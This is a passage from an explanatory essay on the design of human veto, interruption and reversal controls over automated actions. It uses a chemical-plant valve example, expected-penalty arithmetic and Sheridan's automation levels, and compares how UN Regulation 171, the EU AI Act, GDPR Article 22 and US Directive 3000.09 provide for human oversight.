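An operator who has correctly blamed a low reading on a faulty meter may still let the valve close. Company rules may forbid a veto, the operator may not know how to run the reactor afterwards, or objecting may hurt the operator's career. Even if the operator presses the veto button, the valve may close anyway.

### Freedom to veto

Getting permission can take longer than the veto window. For example, a plant might require a shift manager to agree before anyone blocks a safety action. If reaching the manager takes 40 seconds and the veto window is 30 seconds, the window closes before the operator is allowed to press the button, even though the button works. The rule may make sense for slower decisions, such as disabling an alarm for a week, so a company could extend it to valve closings without noticing the problem. Letting the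 operator veto first and explain afterwards would solve it.

To use a veto competently, an operator must be able to find the button and then take over the problem, which means keeping the reactor supplied, testing the meter and watching for a real leak. An operator who has only watched the computer do this may let a doubtful closing go ahead because they are afraid of what follows a veto. The notice could help by describing what happens next, for example that the computer will hold the flow steady for ten minutes while someone inspects the pipe.

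Penalties can make silence the safer choice even for a competent operator. Suppose the operator faces a penalty r, in reprimands and lost standing, for a false veto, and a penalty s for letting a wrong closing through. If the operator thinks the closing has a probability q of being wrong, the expected penalty is (1 − q)r for a veto and qs for silence. A self-interested operator therefore has reason to veto only when q is greater than r/(r + s).

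A veto is better for the plant whenever q, the probability that the closing is wrong, is above about 5%. But the operator can blame a missed mistake on the computer, whereas the operator is held responsible for a false veto. If a false veto brings the operator three times as much blame as a missed mistake (r = 3, s = 1), the operator does better to stay silent unless the closing is at least 75% likely to be wrong.

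To bring the operator's threshold down to 5%, the plant would have to penalise the operator about 20 times as heavily for a missed mistake as for a false veto. Punishing people that heavily for a computer's error would be unfair, particularly if the window was short. It would be more practical to stop penalising honest false vetoes. An operator with nothing personal at stake can weigh the batch against the escaping solvent, although one who cared about neither could veto everything.

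### Commands that come too late or do not last

The stop command needs a route to the valve that does not depend on whatever has gone wrong. If the button works through the same computer that proposed closing the valve, a software fault could freeze the screen and block the veto while the countdown continues. A separately wired switch avoids this. The display should also confirm that the valve's controller has accepted the command, so that an operator whose veto has failed can try something else in the time left.

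The action may also become irreversible before anything visible happens. Suppose the computer switches off a pump ten seconds before it closes the valve, to avoid a pressure surge. If the pump takes a minute to restart and the batch spoils in that minute, the real veto window is 20 seconds, though the screen shows 30. With the response times assumed earlier, 94% of vetoes would take effect in time instead of 99%. The countdown should therefore end when the pump stops.

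Some actions are most dangerous when half finished. For example, a car that abandons a lane change midway may straddle two lanes just as other drivers make room for it. UN Regulation 171, which covers assistance systems that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver supervises, divides a lane change into stages. In the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024), the car first signals and moves towards the lane marking. The manoeuvre itself begins when a front tyre crosses the marking and ends when the rear wheels are fully across.

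Cancelling a lane change has almost no drawback while the car is only signalling. Once a tyre has crossed the marking, the car has to go back or carry on, and either could cause a collision. The proposal requires the car to end the manoeuvre if the driver steers against it, and to remain controllable when that happens. The force needed to override the steering must not exceed 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

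Stopping software can also leave an action half-finished. If someone stops an agent while it is moving customer records between two databases, each database may hold only part of the records. Programmers can group such changes into a transaction, in which either every change takes effect or none does, so that a stop command cancels all of them. Physical processes rarely allow this, so the designer has to decide for each stage whether "stop" should mean going back, holding still or finishing.

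An operator can also veto an action once but fail to stop it when the computer proposes it again. Suppose the faulty meter still reads low, the computer proposes the same closing every half hour, and the operator has an 80% chance of stopping it each time. The chance of stopping five in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An operator who remembers the faulty meter would do better, but a colleague starting the next shift might not know about it.

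Making the veto permanent would prevent this but leave the plant exposed if the pipe later began to leak. Under the UNECE proposal, a car may not start a manoeuvre that the driver has rejected unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent. This is a sensible compromise, but how well it works depends largely on what counts as a change. If a flicker in the meter were enough, the plant computer could keep proposing the same closure. A better rule would be to wait for evidence from something other than the disputed meter.

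### Stopping beforehand, partway or afterwards

A veto leaves the batch unaffected because the valve never moves. An interruption stops the valve partway, after the reactor has lost some of its supply. A reversal reopens the valve after it has closed, which may be too late to save the batch.

Level 7, full automation with notification, can still be as safe as a veto if its actions are easy to reverse. This is true only if the operator reverses at least as large a share of wrong actions as they would have vetoed, without reversing more right ones, and if wrong actions do no lasting harm before the operator undoes them.

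If some harm does occur, the choice depends on its size. Let g be the share of wrong actions that the operator reverses, and L the loss from each one before and during the reversal. With p as the probability that an action is wrong and C as the loss from leaving it in place, reversals save

pg(C − L)

per action on average, compared with phC for vetoes, where h is the timely veto rate.

Suppose a sturdier reactor tolerates a short interruption, and promptly reopening a wrongly closed valve limits the loss to $500 instead of a $10,000 batch. One closing in 50 is wrong, and the attentive operator reverses 80% of wrong closings and 5% of right ones. Suppose also that the veto level costs $50 per closing, $20 for the delay and $30 for supervision. Level 7 avoids the delay, so it gains about $98 per closing over leaving every closing in place, compared with $86 for the veto level.

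In this example, level 7 is better until L reaches $1,250. Its advantage may be larger, because a busy operator can often reverse an action after a veto window would have closed. If that raised g to 90%, level 7 would be better until L reached about $2,200. With the original reactor, reopening the valve does not save the batch, so L equals C and the reversals save nothing.

All this depends on the operator learning of the action, which level 7 guarantees and the levels above it do not. The system's report should also state how long the operator can still reverse the action. A deleted file can be recovered only until someone overwrites the backup, and restoring a confidential file's access settings does not erase copies that people have already made.

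Designers can sometimes make an irreversible action cancellable by delaying its last step. Email programs that offer to "undo" sending a message typically wait a few seconds before sending it, so a user who clicks "undo" within that time is vetoing the action rather than reversing it.

### Who has final authority

Charles Billings, who studied aviation safety at NASA, argued that pilots must remain in command because they are responsible for the flight. To command it, they have to be involved and well informed, and the automation has to be predictable. David Woods also supported the wider principle of human-centred automation. Under this principle, as Inagaki describes it, a person keeps final authority and only that person may decide how to reallocate work between people and machines.

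Levels 1 to 5 satisfy this principle, but Inagaki thinks level 6 and above violate it, because the computer may act while the person is still hesitating. Sheridan, who had helped create level 6, later endorsed this view of it.

A supervisor with a usable veto can forbid any action, which a defender of the veto level could call final authority. In a stricter sense, final authority means that nothing happens without the supervisor's consent, and only levels 5 and below guarantee that. Billings's argument from responsibility supports the stricter sense, because it is hard to hold people responsible for an action that began while they were still trying to understand it.

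People can also give consent in advance. Under the UNECE proposal, driver assistance is off each time the car starts, only a deliberate act by the driver can turn it on, and the driver can turn it off at any time. The driver therefore decides whether to use the system, even if the car then changes lanes without requesting approval. This gives the driver real control, but it is much less specific than approving a particular lane change in particular traffic.

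The main argument for accepting the loss of authority is that people may be unable to act when they most urgently need help, which is also the reasoning behind the A350's automatic descent. Rouse added, in a passage Inagaki quotes, that anyone with enough attention left to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. The computer therefore sometimes has to take the initiative.

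Laboratory studies support both sides. In experiments that Inagaki reviews, people did several tasks at once and automation could take over some of the work. In 1991, Hancock, Arthur and Caird found that people managed resources more efficiently when they chose for themselves whether to hand over a tracking task. In 1993, Hilburn and colleagues found a slight disadvantage when the computer made the choice instead of asking for approval.

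Harris and colleagues found in 1994 that letting people choose when to use automation might be less beneficial when their workload could change abruptly or unexpectedly. In an earlier study, tired participants were less likely to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to. A timed veto falls between leaving the choice to the person and leaving it to the computer, since the computer takes the initiative and the person can refuse. It might combine the advantages of both, but a tired person who neglects to switch the automation on may also fail to stop it.

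The main argument against giving a computer authority is that it may be unreliable. Inagaki points out that it can fail through faulty hardware, software errors or bad data, so people may have to watch it constantly on top of their other work. That extra work could cancel the relief that justified giving it authority.

It seems reasonable for a person to give up final authority when waiting for their consent would probably do more harm than the computer's mistakes. But a person who loses authority should also lose some of the responsibility. Under Regulation 171, however, the driver remains responsible even for manoeuvres that the car starts on its own.

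### What the rules require

Regulation 171 is the only one of the four rules below that requires advance notice of a particular action and time to refuse it.

| Rule | Means of stopping | Time to use it | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Reject the manoeuvre, override it or switch the system off | "Sufficient", with no number of seconds | Notice of the intended manoeuvre |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Override or reverse the output, or stop the system | None stated, but oversight must be effective | The system's limits and how to interpret its output |
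| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention in certain automated decisions | None stated | None stated in the article; official guidance expects a review of the relevant data |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Intervene and terminate an engagement | Before damage becomes unacceptable | An understandable display with feedback on the system's status |

**UN Regulation 171.** The original regulation took effect in September 2024, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The 01 series of amendments added manoeuvres that the car starts itself. They became binding on 26 September 2025, with some changes to the proposed text, according to a United Nations notice (2025).

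Under that proposal, the regulation lets the car begin a manoeuvre it has proposed only if the driver confirms it, which is the approval level on Sheridan's scale. A system-initiated manoeuvre, by contrast, goes ahead unless the driver rejects it. The car must give sufficient notice, and its designers must ensure that the driver has enough time and an easily accessible way to reject the manoeuvre.

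The notice should allow for the complexity of the manoeuvre and the number of other road users. A lane change also needs a second kind of signal, such as a sound, unless the car has established that the driver saw the visual one. If a collision is imminent, the car may give less notice. Under the proposal, the system "shall aim to" provide this advance information, a phrase UNECE uses for requirements that a system may not always be able to meet.

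Other conditions make the driver more likely to be ready to object. The car is not allowed to begin the manoeuvre if, in the previous seven seconds, it has warned the driver to look at the road. The proposal also limits system-initiated manoeuvres to highways and to times when the car still requires hands on the wheel. It sets no minimum veto window, so the manufacturer has to persuade the approval authority that the driver has enough time to object.

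The newer 02 series relaxes some of these limits. It allows system-initiated manoeuvres with hands off the wheel on motorways and with hands on the wheel on all types of road, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). The responsible UN committee adopted the series in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). The previous series became binding six months after formal notification, and on the same timetable this one would enter into force around the start of 2027.

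ETSC objects that people are bad at supervising machines for long periods and then intervening in a split second. It also considers gaze tracking an inadequate safeguard, and UNECE acknowledges that the monitoring systems cannot directly detect when a driver's mind is wandering. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that Norway's representative feared the new version would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had first evaluated the safety of the earlier versions. The chair of the drafting group replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in the previous one.

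Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state.

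Article 14 therefore requires information as well as a stop button, but it does not require notice before each action. Giving someone two seconds to object to a loan refusal would be hard to reconcile with effective oversight, but a system without a veto window might comply if people could easily reverse its decisions. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, the article sets a stricter requirement than a veto, because two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

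Article 26 of the EU AI Act partly protects the freedom to veto. It requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not mention penalties for objecting, but an employee who risks dismissal for every false veto hardly has the necessary support.

These duties do not apply yet. Under the 2026 amendments, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

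Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision, which could get it reversed after it has been made.

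The article does not mention vetoes, so whether an unused veto counts as human involvement is a matter of interpretation. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities requires meaningful oversight by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. Suppose a bank's computer refuses a loan unless an employee objects within an hour. If the employee never opens the file, the refusal is almost certainly based solely on automated processing, because no person considered the data.

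If the employee studies the application and chooses not to object, the bank has a better case that the decision falls outside Article 22. It would need evidence of that review, since an employee who never looked at the application would also have raised no objection. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that an automated credit score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Adding an employee who nearly always follows the score may therefore not take the decision outside Article 22.

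US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one designed to let operators intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The weapon can select and attack targets without further input once someone has activated it.

This definition does not require notice before the first shot. A weapon that its operator could stop only after it had fired once might satisfy it, if the damage from that shot was acceptable. The definition therefore covers interrupting an action as well as vetoing it beforehand. Elsewhere, the directive requires displays that trained operators can easily understand, feedback on the system's status, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and adequate training. All weapons under the directive must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the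 use of force", but this standard does not specify a number of seconds.

The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons from its special senior review, including those that strike equipment, not people, to defend bases and crewed vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks. Waiting for approval could be fatal in these cases, but they also leave an operator the least time to object.
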